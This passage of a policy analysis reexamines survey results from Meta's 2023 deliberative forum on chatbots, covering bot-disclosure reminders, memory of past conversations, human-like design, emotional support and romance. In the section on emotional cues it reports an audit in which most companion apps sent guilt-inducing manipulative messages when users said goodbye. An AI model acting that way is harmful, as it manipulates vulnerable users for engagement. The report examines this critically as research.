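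New York's three-hour reminders are much less frequent than the periodic reminders that gained so much support at the forum, where the example given of "periodically" was every few questions. Someone who sends a message a minute would send 180 before the first reminder, and someone who chats for half an hour each evening would only ever see the opening notice. For the evening user, New York's law is closer to a daily version of notice at registration than to the option participants supported.

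The laws also draw distinctions that the forum's question did not. Participants had to choose how often chatbots should disclose that they are bots, with one answer for all chatbots and all users. A person might well want a single notice from a chatbot that helps with recipes and frequent reminders from one that plays a teenager's girlfriend, but participants could not give that answer.

### What a reminder is meant to do

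A first notice that a chatbot is a bot may tell people something they do not know. The European Commission says the notice is meant to help them make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on the system and judge how far to trust it. A reminder three hours later can less easily serve that purpose, because the user presumably remembers the first notice.

New York lawmaker Alex Bores argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to react to it as they would to a person. In his view, a reminder interrupts that process before they become too attached. On this view, the reminder is meant to affect users' feelings rather than correct a false belief.

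That may be right, but Bores's explanation is a prediction about how people will react and isn't evidence that they do. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", the tendency to stop noticing a message that keeps appearing, so it advises companies to adapt their notices to the situation. If reminders work by interrupting people, the ones they have learned to ignore won't do much. This objection is strongest against a notice with every answer, the option that lost support at the forum.

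A convincing test would randomly assign users of a companion app to receive reminders or not, then compare their attachment to the chatbot and their time spent on it some weeks later. It would also need to test separately the two messages that California combines, because "take a break" could shorten a session even if "this is not a human" had no effect. New York requires the three-hour reminder for adults and California's SB 243 does not, so comparing adults in the two states would be a rougher test, but only if companies haven't turned the reminder on for everyone.

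## Using past conversations and online activity

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can save its user some repetition. Someone who mentioned a nut allergy in March won't have to bring it up again when she asks for a recipe in June. In exchange, a company keeps a record of what people tell its chatbot, and much of that will be more private than an allergy. Participants rated six proposals about this trade-off, which attached different conditions to the use of personal data:

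- Notice means that the company tells users what it does with their data. They may have no way to refuse.
- Permission means that users have agreed to it. If they say nothing, the company leaves their data alone.
- User control means that users can change what happens, for example by deleting their chat history. They may have this power even if nobody asked for their agreement first.

| Data | What the chatbot should do | Condition |
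|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | Use them "even if the user is not informed" | No notice |
| Past conversations | Use them if the user is informed | Notice |
| Past conversations | Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete the chat history | Notice and user control |
| Online activity | Use it to personalise interactions | None mentioned |
| Online activity | Use it with the user's permission | Permission |
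| Neither | Prioritise standardised responses that do not rely on user data or online activity | Does not apply |

Participants never rated a proposal that would require chatbots to get users' permission before remembering past conversations. The forum's results therefore can't show whether people who accept this memory when users are told about it would prefer that users have to turn it on themselves.

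### Past conversations

These are the favour shares, in per cent, before and after the weekend:

| Use of past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| Notice | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| Notice and deletion | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |

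Support for using conversations without notice fell in all four countries. Before the weekend, supporters had outnumbered opponents in Spain (44.9 to 36.2 per cent) and the United States (43.7 to 35.7). Afterwards, opponents outnumbered supporters in all four, though in Spain they fell short of a majority at 47.2 per cent. Between a quarter and almost two fifths of participants still thought a chatbot should use conversations without telling the user.

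After the discussions, support for letting chatbots use a person's history was 40 to 50 percentage points higher if the person was notified. Letting people also see and delete the history added only another 3 to 7 points, but support had little room to rise because about three quarters of participants or more already supported its use with notice.

Average ratings also capture shifts among people who were already in favour, such as a move from 7 to 9. Before the weekend, participants in each country rated the version with deletion at most 0.25 points above the version with notice alone. Afterwards the gap was between 0.48 and 0.74 points. In the control group, the gap shrank in three countries and grew only in Spain. Participants seem to have come to distinguish more sharply between knowing about a record and being able to erase it.

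These are the differences in differences, with an asterisk on results that are significant at the 5 per cent level:

| Use of past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | −1.148* | −0.46 | −0.491* | −0.595* |
| Notice | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.895* | 0.00 |
| Notice and deletion | +0.567* | +0.33 | +0.987* | +0.513* |

The fall in support for use without notice is the forum's most consistent effect, and the effect in Brazil is the largest for any proposal in any country. The Brazilian control group's average rating rose by only 0.09 points, so nearly all of the effect comes from participants lowering their ratings. Participants started 0.67 points below the control group and ended 1.83 points below it, so the effect doesn't look like regression to the mean.

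Brazilians aged 18 to 24 were initially more supportive than older participants of chatbots using past conversations and online activity without notice, but their support fell by about 30 points, according to Chang and colleagues. Although they make up less than a sixth of the Brazilian sample, a fall that large would account for about two fifths of the national drop. The sample included only about 50 of them, so the 30-point figure is rough.

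German participants lowered their ratings by 0.91 points, almost as much as the Brazilians. But the average rating in the German control group, which had no discussions, also fell by 0.45 points, and the difference between the two declines isn't statistically significant.

Support for the version with deletion rose significantly in Brazil, Spain and the United States. The American result is the easiest to interpret because support in the control group barely changed (+0.01), whereas nearly half of the effect in Brazil came from a fall in the control group. For the version with notice alone, the effect was significant only in Spain, although Broxmeyer wrote for Meta that agreement had risen as a result of the deliberations.

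After the weekend, people cared more about the conditions under which chatbots use their data. The share who agreed that chatbots raise concerns about privacy and data security rose in every country, by 2 to 10 points, but support for chat memory with deletion also rose in every country.

### Online activity

The other kind of data comes from outside the chatbot. The proposals don't define "online activity", which could mean anything from search history to purchases. The favour shares, again in per cent before and after, were:

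| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use online activity, no condition mentioned | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
| Use online activity with permission | 83.9 → 83.2 | 58.6 → 58.4 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 67.7 → 70.6 |
| Prioritise standardised responses | 51.0 → 61.2 | 49.4 → 57.0 | 52.7 → 57.2 | 59.0 → 64.6 |

When no condition was mentioned, only Brazil and Spain had majorities in favour of chatbots using past conversations and online activity. All four countries had majorities in favour if users gave permission, and support for this rose by 18 to 27 points after the discussions.

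Asking permission to use online activity raised support by much less than the 40 to 50 points that notice added for past conversations. This difference doesn't show that people care more about notice than about permission, because the two baseline proposals were worded differently. The one on conversations specified that the user would not know, while the one on online activity didn't mention permission, so participants could assume that the company would ask as usual. If the second baseline had included the words "even without the user's permission", support for it would probably have been lower and the gain from permission larger.

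The forum itself had little measurable effect on support for these three proposals. Only one of the 12 difference-in-differences estimates is significant, a rise of 0.509 points in Brazilian support for standardised responses. Even if the forum had no effect, there would be a nearly even chance of at least one significant result among the 12. The estimates for standardised responses are positive in all four countries, though, so the forum may have slightly increased support for that proposal.

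Chang and colleagues write that standardised responses were more popular overall than the use of online activity with no condition mentioned. That is true in Germany and the United States, but after the weekend the use of online activity was the more popular of the two in Brazil and Spain.

### German reluctance about online activity

After the weekend, 74.4 per cent of German participants accepted chatbots using past conversations if users were informed, but only 58.4 per cent accepted chatbots using online activity if users gave permission. Requiring permission is the stronger safeguard, so the difference in safeguards can't explain the lower support for using online activity.

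The kind of data probably explains the difference. A woman who tells a chatbot about her divorce has chosen to do so, and she can expect the subject to come up again there. She never meant her browsing history for the chatbot and probably couldn't list what is in it, so she would be permitting the use of a record she has not seen. Some Germans may also doubt that permission means much in practice, given how often people click "accept" to get rid of a pop-up. Both explanations are guesses, because the survey tables do not include people's reasons.

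The makeup of the participant group doesn't explain the reluctance. German participants were initially 0.94 points less favorable than the control group toward the use of online activity when no condition was mentioned. But when the proposal included permission, the two groups gave almost the same average rating before the event (5.81 and 5.84) and similar ones after it (6.01 and 5.92).

General anxiety about privacy doesn't seem to be the explanation either. After the weekend, 68.8 per cent of German participants agreed that chatbots raise concerns about privacy and data security, a smaller share than in Spain or the United States. The Germans were the oldest of the four samples, but the age gaps that Chang and colleagues describe among them were on other subjects.

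### Support for both personalised and standardised responses

Majorities in every country wanted chatbots to use online activity with permission, and majorities in every country also wanted them to prioritise responses that use no personal data. Many of these must be the same people. In Brazil, 83.2 per cent backed the first proposal and 61.2 per cent the second, which adds up to 144.4 per cent. At least 44.4 per cent of Brazilians must therefore have backed both:

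minimum overlap = support for personalisation + support for standardised responses − 100

The same calculation gives a minimum overlap of 36.8 per cent in Spain, 35.2 per cent in the United States and 15.4 per cent in Germany. The true overlap could be much larger, up to 57 per cent in Germany. Anyone with the individual answers, which Goyal and colleagues analysed for other purposes, could count the overlap exactly.

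Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could support both. The two are compatible, since a chatbot could "prioritise" standardised responses by giving them to everyone at first, then personalise them for people who switch that on. Chang and colleagues read the results in much this way, as a wish for personalisation that is off by default and requires users' permission. But the figures would look the same if some participants just tended to agree with any reasonable-sounding proposal.

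A forced choice could have done so. The forum came close to one with its two-sided question about help with relationships. For personal data, the survey could have offered three options: personalised unless the user switches it off, standardised unless the user switches personalisation on, and standardised for everyone. Someone who had rated both proposals 8 would then have had to pick a default, which is the decision a company faces. A choice between only personalised and standardised responses would have been less useful, because people who want personalisation only on request could not have said so.

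The German results don't show clearly which proposal was more popular. The share in favour was 1.4 percentage points higher for personalisation with permission, but the average rating was higher for standardised responses, at 6.17 compared with 6.01. Asking participants to choose between the two might have settled the question. In the United States, both proposals had an average rating of 6.78.

### Chatbot memory since 2023

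Memory has since become common in chatbots. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports that ChatGPT stores facts about each user and that Google's Gemini uses the user's search history. These closely resemble the forum's two kinds of data, past conversations and online activity.

According to a Meta help page, the company's own chatbot, Meta AI, saves details when a user asks it to and may also save relevant ones automatically. It then displays "Memory updated", and users can delete what it has saved. This gives users notice and some control, an approach that the forum informed, according to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*. But in early 2025 a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not offer an opt-out from its memory features, as Alicia Shapiro reported for AiNews, so users could delete a memory but could not withhold permission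 for the chatbot to save new ones.

ChatGPT also creates most of its memories without a request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined real users' memories and found that 96 per cent were created without a direct command. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95.36 per cent of 7,051 memory updates were automatic, and argued that this contradicts OpenAI's claim that users are "in control" of what ChatGPT remembers. The contradiction is only partial, because OpenAI's documentation also tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. Users who read it know this can happen, but they don't decide each time what ChatGPT saves.

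Notice only helps if people understand it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China and found several misconceptions about how memory works. Some thought a chatbot forgot everything once a conversation ended, while others thought their chats went straight into the training data. The interviewees whose ages are listed were all in their twenties or just under, and most were highly educated, so a broader group might well know less. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development with ChatGPT, 17 of 20 participants already knew that it personalises its answers. One of them still decided to switch memory off for some tasks after learning what it had stored.

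People seem less aware of how companies use chats for purposes other than memory. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* found that 53 per cent of American adults polled in June 2026 did not know or weren't sure that AI companies use conversations for training. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in such results.

Later research is fairly consistent with the forum's finding that people accept chatbot memory under certain conditions. Participants in Meta's 2024 forum also supported AI systems that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, both the treatment and control groups wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations.

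Being able to delete data may also affect what people are willing to say. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) compared several privacy controls for chatbots that offer emotional support. About a third of participants (116 people) said that such controls, above all deletion, allow deeper or more honest disclosure. If this holds in practice, a delete button could lead users to share more sensitive data.

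But deletion does not solve every problem with memory. Someone may be glad that a chatbot knows about a bereavement and still not want it mentioned on a cheerful evening. Users of AI companions interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) wanted memory to fit the situation and the mood, and the study concludes that permission and control work at several layers. The forum's proposals covered whether a chatbot may use past conversations, but not when it should bring them up.

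It is less clear that memory makes much difference to how people experience a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users over repeated sessions and found that those whose chatbot had memory did not rate it as more competent or appropriate than the control group did. They also did not regret sharing information any more than the control group did.

Studies of chatbot users also miss people who avoid chatbots because of privacy concerns. In a February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that privacy was one of the common reasons American adults gave for never using chatbots. The forum's volunteers probably included few such people, so its results may somewhat overestimate support for chat memory.

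## How human-like a chatbot should be

The forum defined a human-like chatbot as one that appears as human as possible in the way it writes and interacts with users. This definition concerns a chatbot's manner, which is separate from whether it hides that it is a machine. A chatbot that makes jokes and asks about your holiday may be clearly labelled as a bot, and customers may mistake a stiff helpdesk bot for an employee because it signs its messages "Daniel".

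One question simply asked whether chatbots should be human-like, with answers running from "not humanlike" to "humanlike". Two proposals went further and asked about making them "as humanlike as possible", with and without notice to the user. These are the shares in favour, in per cent, before and after the weekend:

| Design | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like, no condition mentioned | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
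| As human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |

On the plain question, supporters ended well ahead of opponents in Brazil (48.2 to 34.0 per cent) and Spain (53.7 to 33.2), and slightly ahead in the United States (43.4 to 39.0). In Germany, opponents ended ahead, 45.4 to 39.6.

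Participants agreed much more in opposing human-like chatbots that don't notify users, with between 64 per cent (Brazil) and 79 per cent (Germany) against them after the weekend. Support was 33 to 43 percentage points higher if users were notified. The average rating for human-like design without notice fell in all four countries, but only Brazil's fall is significant after subtracting the control group's change (−0.522). In Germany, participants' ratings fell by 0.69 points, but the control group's fell by 0.50 too.

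Chang and colleagues think these answers show how important "user consent" was to participants, but the proposals only mention informing users. They also don't specify what users would be told, which could be that they are talking to a bot or that the bot is human-like by design.

The version with notice was 8 to 18 points more popular than the plain question in every country, even though it described chatbots that are as human-like as possible. Some people may have answered the plain question while imagining a chatbot that users didn't know was a chatbot. Others may find it easier to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement than to choose between two ends of a scale. The results can't separate the two explanations.

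### The shift in Spain

Spanish support on the plain question rose by 16 points, the largest rise for any option on this subject. Opposition fell by 7.9 points, and the share in the middle or without an opinion fell by 8.1. Chang and colleagues write that 16 per cent of Spanish participants "changed their minds", but the 16-point rise is a net figure, and not all of the new supporters had previously held a view.

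The published control group tables leave out the plain question, so there is no way to check how much of the shift would have happened anyway. The closest substitute is the version with notice, for which these are the changes in the average rating (the asterisk marks a significant effect):

| Human-like, if the user is informed | Participants | Control group | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
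| Brazil | +0.40 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Germany | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.30 |
| Spain | +0.896 | +0.20 | +0.696* |
| United States | +0.10 | +0.397 | −0.30 |

The Spanish effect is one of the forum's more convincing results. The two groups started almost level, at 5.38 and 5.35, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, and most of the effect comes from participants raising their ratings. On the plain question, their average rose by 0.78. Assuming the control group moved by 0.20 there too, the effect would be almost 0.6 points. Only a much larger change in the control group could account for the shift.

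The share of Spanish participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose by 8.8 points, about twice as much as in the other countries. This may have contributed to the change, but they didn't become more favourable to everything, since their average rating for human-like design without notice fell from 3.20 to 2.78. The tables don't include participants' reasons, so it remains unclear why the change happened only in Spain.

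In the United States, participants' support for the version with notice rose from 47.1 to 51.7 per cent, a majority well within the margin of error. That majority can't be attributed to the forum, because the American control group raised its average rating by 0.397 points without any briefing or discussion. The control group's change was significant and about four times the participants' own.

### What "as human-like as possible" asks for

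A chatbot that is as human-like as possible would presumably have moods, hold grudges and tell stories about its childhood, and would do so more convincingly each year as the technology improves. Someone who likes a friendly tone but doesn't want software to invent a childhood has good reason to oppose the proposal. In the results, that person is counted together with someone who wants a chatbot to have almost no human-like traits.

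None of the proposals participants rated offered a moderate amount of warmth. A 5 on either of the two proposals means a middling opinion of maximum warmth, not a wish for a medium amount. On the plain question, a 5 could mean either a wish for a medium amount or no preference.

Later experiments suggest that many people would prefer a moderately human-like chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers changed the model's internal activity to turn its "relationship-seeking" up or down. Relationship-seeking covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. Each participant got one of five settings, from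 −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

People found the chatbot most engaging when its warmth was set to +0.5, and liked it less at full strength. They initially rated warmer versions 11 points more engaging than colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the difference fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. They never found the warmer versions more helpful. The typical model released in 2025 would be at about +0.28 on the warmth scale, so there may be room for a little more warmth before users start to object.

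The effect of warmth also levelled off in a smaller experiment, reported in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026). Raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium made it seem about one point more human on a seven-point scale, but raising it from medium to maximal made no significant difference. The 115 participants were mostly students in Los Angeles.

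How much a chatbot should talk about its own feelings may depend on what it looks like. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, gave 193 university students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor. When it looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it revealed a little about its own experiences, and less close if it described deep emotions. When it looked human, they generally responded better to deeper disclosure. In an American sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people liked and trusted a chatbot less when it claimed to have a relationship with them, and even saw it as less human-like.

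*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. After 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with a bot for about four minutes, 76.2 per cent said they would prefer a more human-like one, which is far more enthusiasm than the forum found with its plain question. But the researchers had told the bot not to claim human characteristics, so people could want a more human-like bot than this one and still reject the most human-like option. The sample also included countries outside the forum, such as Indonesia and Nigeria, and people may answer differently after a pleasant chat about food than after a debate about policy.

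### Gender and age

The largest gap between Brazilian men and women on any proposal was over human-like design. Chang and colleagues report that men's support rose from 59.9 to 62.7 per cent while women's fell from 52.7 to 48.8. These can't be favour shares, because men and women would then both be above the national figure of 48.2 per cent. They fit the average ratings multiplied by ten:

(0.505 × 6.27) + (0.495 × 4.88) = 5.58

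The published Brazilian average is 5.59, and the figures from before the weekend match just as closely. So the men's average probably rose from 5.99 to 6.27 and the women's fell from 5.27 to 4.88, which would widen the gap from 0.72 to 1.39 points. With about 170 people of each sex, the final gap is probably real, but the widening could easily be due to chance.

Age was the bigger divide in the United States. Before the discussions, Americans aged 44 and under were about 15 to 20 points more favourable to the human-like proposals than those aged 45 and over, and the gap was among the most persistent afterwards. If these figures are also ratings multiplied by ten, the gap is 1.5 to 2 points on the 0-to-10 scale. It is large either way, and it partly explains the even split among Americans as a whole.

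The same doubt applies to the 20-point gap between American chatbot users and non-users. If the gap is really 2 rating points, the large number of users in the sample would raise the American average by about 0.8 points, and the earlier estimate of 8 percentage points would be wrong.

Increased chatbot use explains little of the Spanish shift. Spanish users were about 15 points more favourable than non-users, and the share of users rose by 9.4 percentage points between the surveys. If every new user had adopted the views of existing users, support would have risen by about 1.4 points (15 times 0.094), or 0.14 points on the rating scale.

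### Human-like design when users know it is a machine

Most participants accepted human-like design if users were told they were talking to a chatbot. Telling users probably does not stop them from responding to a chatbot as they would to a person. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), describes an experiment by Park and colleagues in which empathic language made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly identified as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Writing style seems to matter more than a face or a name. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), an AI agent with a human photo and name seemed more human when it wrote like a person than when it wrote like a machine.

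Less evidence supports the fear that human-like design makes people trust chatbots too much. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told 2,400 people in six countries, including Brazil, Germany and the United States, that they were talking to an AI. Some got a neutral bot with a robot emoji, and others got a warm, informal one with a human name and varying response times. People rated the warm bot as more human-like and sent it more messages. But in a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the AI, both groups entrusted practically the same amount.

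Brazil was an exception because the human-like version increased Brazilians' self-reported trust and made them more inclined to use AI again and to see it as a friend. This result is only suggestive, since about 100 people used each version in each country, but the forum also found the most support in Brazil for human-like design, provided users are notified. The conversations were short and about everyday subjects, so the results may not apply to questions about health or money. The researchers also did the work at Google, which sells a chatbot.

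Trust in a chatbot seems to depend more on its competence than on its warmth. Kadambi and colleagues found that going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.6 points for warmth. This is reassuring as long as people can tell when a chatbot is competent. If they can't, they may trust a fluent, confident chatbot more than they should, even if it seems robotic.

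Human-like design may also encourage people to reveal more about themselves, which matters because participants were so concerned about chat records. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions made people more comfortable sharing personal information (by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more reliant on the chatbot (by 2.7 points). These effects are small, but they came from brief daily chats over one month.

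People can confide in a chatbot while knowing it isn't a person. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American users, most of whom thought that AI could not care about them or share their feelings. They still told it highly sensitive things, because it seemed to understand their situation and was helpful. The study recruited only people who had already experienced a chatbot as empathic, so it can't show how common this is. But it suggests that labeling a chatbot as a bot does little to protect privacy, because these users already knew they were talking to one.

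Even the belief that a chatbot is only a machine may weaken with use. In the British trial, a single conversation had no effect on whether people believed that AI really is conscious, but after four weeks, those who had talked to the warmer versions scored about 5 points higher out of 100 on that belief than those who had talked to the colder ones. Most still thought it wasn't conscious.

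## Emotional support, romance and help with relationships

Participants rated proposals about chatbots detecting when a user sounds upset, encouraging the user to talk about it, playing the part of a romantic partner, and helping the user write to a real partner.

### Noticing feelings and drawing them out

One proposal would let chatbots use "the user's emotional cues" to help direct the conversation. The wording doesn't define cues, but it suggests signs of feeling that the user has already given, such as curt replies or a long message sent at three in the morning. Another proposal would let chatbots use "conversational tactics" to get users to express their "deepest thoughts and feelings". Both had the same stated purpose, offering "the greatest potential support", and both required notice. These are the shares in favour, in per cent, before and after the weekend:

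| What the chatbot may do, with notice | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use emotional cues | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
| Use tactics to draw out feelings | 63.6 → 71.2 | 55.5 → 56.2 | 57.9 → 66.3 | 56.9 → 56.4 |

Both proposals had majority support in every country. Chang and colleagues write that drawing out feelings was the less popular proposal in all four countries, but it was slightly more popular in Brazil. Both proposals included notice, so the results can't show how much notice affected support.

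The forum seems to have raised support for using cues in Germany and Spain, where the difference-in-differences estimates are both significant (+0.618 and +0.614). In each country, the participants and the control group started within 0.2 points of each other and then diverged, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation. Brazilian participants' average rating rose by 0.48 points, but the control group's rose by 0.49 without any discussion. None of the effects on support for drawing out feelings is significant, even in Spain, where support rose by 8.4 points.

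Participants in Meta's 2024 forum, held in five other countries, also favoured AI agents that respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

Many people supported these features without expecting chatbots to make people less lonely. Of the statements about AI that participants judged, "People will feel less lonely with AI chatbots" got the least agreement across the four countries. Spain was the only country where a majority agreed after the weekend. In Germany, 38.9 per cent agreed after the weekend, while 76.3 per cent supported the use of emotional cues, so at least 37 per cent of German participants supported cues without agreeing with the statement. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more American adults think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support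 than think they help.

### Why Germans distinguished between the two

After the weekend, support for the two proposals differed by 20 points in Germany and by 5 points or less in the other countries. At least a fifth of German participants therefore supported the use of cues but not the use of tactics. The gap can't be due to notice or the stated purpose, because both were the same in each proposal.

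The German control group also rated cues higher, by 0.84 points in the first survey and 0.91 in the second. Among participants, the gap grew from 1.13 to 1.59 points. Germans evidently made this distinction before they discussed it, and the weekend may have strengthened it.

One possible reason is that a chatbot responding to cues works with what the user has already shown, while one that draws out her deepest feelings gets her to reveal something she might have kept to herself. German participants were more reluctant about online activity than about past conversations, which fits this explanation.

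Another possible reason is the word "tactics", which suggests that someone is trying to manipulate you. A German translation may have sounded even more calculating, which would have affected the control group too. The organisers could have tested this by replacing "tactics" with "questions" for a random half of the sample.

Some companies do use such tactics for purposes other than support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which sent manipulative messages when users said goodbye, such as ones meant to make them feel guilty. These messages increased engagement. Anyone who had used an app like that would have had good reason to doubt that the tactics in the proposal were meant to be supportive.

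It is less clear whether confiding in a chatbot makes people more attached to it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that it does, because talking without inhibition can bring relief and encourage further intimacy. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) draws on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults with current or past chatbot romances, and concludes that the features of companion chatbots work together to "manufacture intimacy".

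*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found little sign of this. It surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, twice over about a year. People who confided more at the start were not using chatbots more intensively a year later, nor significantly more for companionship. People who used chatbots heavily at the start did confide more later, so heavy use may lead to confiding rather than the reverse. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey.

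### Romance in three wordings

Participants rated three proposals that bear on romantic relationships with chatbots. These are the shares in favour, again in per cent:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to limit conversations to "friendly companionship only" | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
| Let informed users use chatbots as they like, "including romantic relationships" | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
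| Let users interact "in any way they desire within legal bounds", informed or not | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |

Apparent support for chatbot romance depends heavily on which proposal is quoted, above all in Brazil. Judging by the first row alone, almost four fifths of Brazilians want chatbots to stay out of romance, while the last row alone would suggest that almost two thirds accept a freedom that would include it.

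The proposal about legal bounds is the more permissive of the two that would give users freedom. It doesn't require notice, and it also covers romance, since a romance between an adult and a chatbot is presumably legal in all four countries. Anyone who supports it therefore has good reason to support romance for informed users. Yet at least 26 per cent of Brazilians supported the general freedom but not the version that named romance. The minimum is about 10 per cent in Germany and Spain and 5 per cent in the United States.

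Many people who agreed that users should be free to do as they like probably didn't picture what some users would like to do. This is a common problem with questions about liberty, and it makes support for a general freedom poor evidence of support for any particular use of it.

The two proposals differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of naming romance. The phrase "within legal bounds" may have reassured people. The Behavioral Insights Team found that legality was especially important to American participants, but support for the proposal containing it was lowest in the United States, so the phrase doesn't seem to have persuaded many people there. Notice should have helped the romance proposal, since it made almost everything else at the forum more popular. The effect of naming romance may therefore be larger than the gap in support.

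The gap between the shares of participants in favour of the two proposals narrowed over the weekend in every country, falling from 24 points to 10 in Germany. But the control group's average ratings of the two proposals also moved closer together in all four countries, and in Brazil and Spain they did so by more than the participants' average ratings. The narrowing alone therefore doesn't show that discussion made people apply their principles more consistently.

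Some participants also supported proposals that look contradictory. In Brazil, 78.2 per cent wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship and 37.7 per cent wanted informed users to be free to have romances with them, so at least 15.9 per cent supported both. The minimum overlap was 15.0 per cent in Germany, 13.8 per cent in Spain and 9.4 per cent in the United States. Someone could reasonably support both by wanting ordinary chatbots to stay friendly and specialised apps to offer romance to adults who seek it out. None of the proposals distinguished between kinds of chatbot, so the results don't show how many people held that view.

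Limiting chatbots to friendly companionship could hurt people who already have a romance with one. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* cites earlier research in which some people experienced the sudden withdrawal of an AI companion as a betrayal, or even as the death of someone irreplaceable. Forum participants rated a rule about how companies should train chatbots, but not what should happen to users already attached to one.

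### Whether the forum changed opinions on romance

German support for romance with notice rose by 11.5 points, and the difference in differences, +0.601, is significant. That figure probably overstates the forum's effect, because German participants' first ratings were 1.1 points below the control group's, the widest initial gap on any German proposal, and then moved towards them. Participants' ratings of the limit to friendly companionship also moved towards the control group's, falling from 0.64 points above them and producing a significant effect of −0.433. Regression to the mean, rather than the discussions, could account for much of this apparent rise in Germans' tolerance of romance.

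Support in Spain for allowing romance with chatbots if users are given notice rose by 7.1 points. The average rating rose by 0.30 among participants and by 0.38 in the control group, so there is no reason to attribute the increase to the discussions.

### What participants said about romance

The Behavioral Insights Team read a sample of the conversations and reported that participants in Spain and Brazil "felt strongly against" romantic relationships between people and chatbots. The survey gives a different impression. After the weekend, opposition to the romance proposal was highest in Germany, at 50.5 per cent, followed by Spain (47.4), Brazil (45.7) and the United States (42.6). Brazil had the highest average rating of the four, 4.70, so it was the least opposed by that measure.

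The limit to friendly companionship had its highest average rating in Brazil, at 7.98, barely above Germany's 7.94. The countries' ratings on both proposals are too close to rank reliably with samples of this size.

The survey and the Behavioral Insights Team's published summary of the discussions may also measure different things. Two people who detest an idea can set the tone of a ten-person discussion, but each counts only once in the survey. The summary gives no count of the speakers who objected. It picks out the Spanish and Brazilian objections as distinctive, but doesn't describe Germans and Americans as relaxed about romance.

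It can be hard to infer people's positions from what they say in a discussion. The observer from Democracy Technologies heard one participant call romance with chatbots creepy, but perhaps less harmful than prostitution. Someone reading the transcript could classify that participant as strongly opposed, although the participant might have given the proposal a 4.

Opinions differed more within countries than between them. Chang and colleagues report that American men were about 20 points more favourable to romance than American women. Before the discussions, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to romance and the related proposals about users' freedom. These figures may be average ratings multiplied by ten, as with human-like design, but the gaps are large either way. American chatbot users were also much more favourable than non-users, and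 the sample included many of them, so support for romance among all American adults was probably lower than the forum's 36.6 per cent.

Young people weren't always more permissive. In Spain, participants aged 18 to 24 became less favourable to romance over the weekend, while older participants became more favourable. That result is based on only about 35 young people, so it could easily be due to chance.

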